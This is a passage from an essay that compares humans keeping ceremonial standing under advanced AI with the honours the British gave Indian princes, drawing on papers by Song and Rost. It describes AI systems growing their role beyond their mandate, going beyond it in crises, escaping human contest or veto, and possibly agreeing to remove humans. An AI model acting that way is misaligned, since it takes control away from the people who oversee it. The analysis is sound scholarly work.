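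A minister approving a budget is also in a very different position from a lonely person copying out love letters. An official has colleagues, rules and usually some training, and may have to defend the decision in public. These safeguards could keep official approval more meaningful than approval in the worst consumer cases. But an official with hundreds of AI recommendations to sign may have less time for each than the letter-writer had. Consumer conversations cannot show which effect is stronger.

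Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else is not always disempowering, and neither is losing a skill. A driver who relies on satellite navigation still chooses where to go. By that standard, a minister who let AI work out the details of a policy could keep effective power, provided the minister understood the main choice and could make a different one.

### The case for ceremonial standing

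Ceremonial standing would likely be worth something to people who had lost power. The princes lobbied, quarrelled and spent money over honours, and psychological research suggests that the desire for status is basic and widespread. Some people would probably be glad to stop making decisions. If AI governed well, an honoured place and a secure income could give people a better life than most have had under human rulers.

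Ceremonial standing can also preserve a claim, as the Nizam's title to Berar did. A parliament that only approved laws drafted by AI would still have members, procedures and a building. If its members ever wanted to refuse a law, they would not need to set up a new institution first, though their refusal might have no effect.

*The Many Kings Problem*, a 2026 working paper by Song, makes the boldest argument for the value of human standing. Song imagines AI systems that surpass people at everything but differ in their design and training. These systems could carry out rules extremely well and still disagree about who had the right to make those rules. Song calls the ability to end such disputes "legitimacy closure" and argues that intelligence does not provide it, because cleverer parties just produce better arguments for their own side.

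Suppose several AI systems share a supply of energy and computing power. In an emergency, one group takes more than its allocation, which prevents a disaster. The others may agree that this turned out well but still disagree about who can declare an emergency next time, or who should review the decision.

Voting may not help. Song relies here on a theorem by Christian List and Philip Pettit about combining judgements on connected questions. A simple case with three systems shows the difficulty:

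| | Was it a real emergency? | Do the rules allow taking more in an emergency? | Was the group entitled to take more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | Yes | No | No |
| System C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each system's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such inconsistency if it accepts every combination of consistent views, counts every voter equally and treats every question the same way.

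Song argues that AI systems might keep an outside authority, which the paper calls an anchor, whenever doing so is less burdensome than an endless dispute. Humans would have one unusual qualification for this role, since they built the first AI systems. They could fill it without being wise, as long as all parties expected a human's ruling to end the argument.

Human authority would suit slow questions, such as where the system's authority comes from or who has the final word, but not emergencies that unfold too fast for people to do more than review them afterwards.

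The Mughal emperor had a similar use for the mutineers of 1857, though it gave him little control over what they did.

Song's argument has some serious gaps. The theorem shows that every voting rule has a drawback, but committees and courts routinely work despite such drawbacks. They may vote only on the premises or give one judge the final word. The AI systems would first have to agree on a procedure. That is closer to the problem Song has in mind, but the theorem does not show that they would fail to agree. They might also choose a different anchor. Song lists computer code, measured performance and property law as competitors, and a random draw would presumably require fewer resources than any of them. If they wanted human judges, a few dozen might be enough.

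Song also admits that the argument depends on there being many independent AI systems. A few companies with overlapping infrastructure now dominate advanced AI development, and an AI system can be copied or merged with another far more easily than a rival state can be conquered. Song says that an arrangement in which several authorities coexist, and humans keep a place among them, is "not the structurally favored regime" in these conditions.

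Song describes three stages by which a useful outside authority can lose its influence. The powerful parties first recognise it, then gradually stop deferring to it, and finally call on it in a crisis and find that it no longer settles anything. Song sees this pattern in the independent review boards of online platforms, which lose their value when the company narrows their remit and declines to follow their advice.

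The Company's treatment of the emperor fits the first two stages well, but the rebels still wanted to act in his name. An authority can apparently survive after the people who set it up stop respecting it, as long as someone else still believes in it.

It is also unclear whether this kind of role would be ceremonial. If AI systems obeyed human rulings, the people who made those rulings would have effective power over at least the disputes they decided. If the systems also wrote the rulings and told people which one to sign, the role could shrink to something like the letter-writer's. Song allows for the second outcome by saying that the content of a final decision matters less than the expectation that it ends the argument.

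### A status that someone else can withdraw

Pettit, who helped prove the voting theorem, is better known as a defender of republican political theory. Republicans in this sense need not object to kings. They hold that a person is not free if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices, even if nobody ever uses that power. A slave with a kind master may go years without a harsh order but is still not free, because the kindness could stop at any time. Pettit calls this condition domination.

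Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this test to a superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking that countries keep their treaties. He assumes fairly favourable conditions, in which the AI tries to do its job, human governments keep all their other powers, and people can suspend or replace the AI and must renew its mandate periodically. He still concludes that the AI would dominate them.

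A legal right to override the AI does not give people the practical ability to do so. Legislators can control an independent central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target, question its governor and appoint a new one. They could not control a far more capable AI this way if they could not tell whether its decisions were good or whether their attempts to stop it would work.

The AI's role could also grow without any seizure of power. Rost describes governments giving it new tasks because it performed well on the old ones, or letting it exceed its mandate during a crisis and approving this afterwards. Some problems would also have no clear boundary. British paramountcy over the princes also grew partly by precedent.

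Non-domination is one of Rost's six standards. The AI also fails on legitimacy, on staying within its proper scope and on avoiding a single point of failure. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that legitimacy and domination need new political theory.

An obvious objection is that Rost builds his conclusion into his premises, because he applies standards from democratic and republican theory to an AI he has defined as too capable for people to supervise. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they do not automatically condemn every authority. That is a fair defence of the standards in general, but it does less to defend the verdict on domination, which follows almost directly from the assumption that people could not contest the AI's decisions. The useful part of his argument is that good intentions and a formal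 veto do not change that verdict.

Rost considers only one AI, and he thinks several systems with different goals might check one another and improve the result. Song's paper describes such a world, but people there are not much more secure in Pettit's sense. They survive because the AI systems cannot agree to get rid of them, which gives them no control over any of the systems. If the systems came to agree, Song writes, "no amount of human strategy" could reverse the outcome.

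The princes' honours show how status can become a means of domination. The government that granted the honours could punish a prince by reducing his gun salute or taking away his titles, so a prince with more honours had more to lose by displeasing it.

In Pettit's republican theory, a person with a kind master may be quite content but is still unfree. The objection therefore suggests that people's satisfaction with ceremonial standing would not settle whether the arrangement was acceptable. It does not prove that ceremonial standing would fail to satisfy them.

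### How far the Indian comparison holds

The British gave the princes honours partly because they needed their help against rebels and foreign enemies. By the end of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, machines can do almost everything that people do, so AI systems would have little to gain from human cooperation unless Song is right about legitimacy.

People's help would probably matter most early on, while workers and voters could still obstruct the change. That would also be their best time to bargain for something more durable than honours. When Mountbatten dropped the princes in 1947, they learned how quickly those who grant honours can lose interest.

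Most of the larger princes also had real power at home, which may have done more than their gun salutes to keep them content. Rost's limited AI would similarly leave human governments in charge of some areas, at least until its role began to grow. In the fuller version of gradual disempowerment, people would have no comparable power, although they might still control their homes, friendships and local clubs.

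That could be enough for many people, who have never governed anything and would not miss governing. In one respect it would be better than what the princes had, because a prince's authority at home was power over subjects who mostly had no say in how he used it. If a few people kept control of AI, they might have the kind of freedom the princes had, with everyone else in the position of the subjects.

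High rank was valuable partly because few rulers had it. A government could give everyone an income, but not precedence over everyone else. If it gave grand titles to the whole population, people would soon look for some smaller distinction that their neighbours lacked.

This is less discouraging because people can compete on many separate scales. A respected gardener need not care how chess players are ranked, and the Wikipedia award had a small effect even though hardly anyone outside the site would have heard of it. Some forms of standing also don't need to be scarce, since every citizen can have a vote and equality before the law without reducing anyone else's. But if AI made all the important decisions, the vote would be closer to an honour than to a power, and nobody knows how long people would keep valuing it.

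An honour also needs an audience that understands it. British officials and Indian princes disagreed about what a khilat or a banner meant, but both cared about rank, and each prince knew that other princes were counting the guns in his salute. An AI system need not care about rank in this way. It could easily produce unlimited praise, and people might value it less once they realised that everyone was getting it.

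People who had lost power to AI might not realise it, or might not mind. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Jedlička cites research in which people treat human-like machines as social partners and form lasting attachments to them. An AI system's approval could therefore matter a great deal to some people, even if no one else saw it. Their relationship with the system would be closer to a private attachment than to the public standing that Takht Singh defended at Ajmer.

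The British controlled the scale of honours as well as the individual awards, so they could devalue a 21-gun salute by raising the viceroy's to 31. An AI system that managed public honours would have the same control. If it also produced most of the books, films and conversation that people learned from, it could have more influence over what they admired than the viceroys ever had over Rajput opinion.

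Respect from peers, like Fateh Singh's standing among the Rajputs, is harder for a ruler to take away than official honours. People who lost power to AI might do best to seek respect from one another instead of official honours. This would give them only limited protection, since the viceroy still decided how much of Fateh Singh's defiance to tolerate despite his standing.
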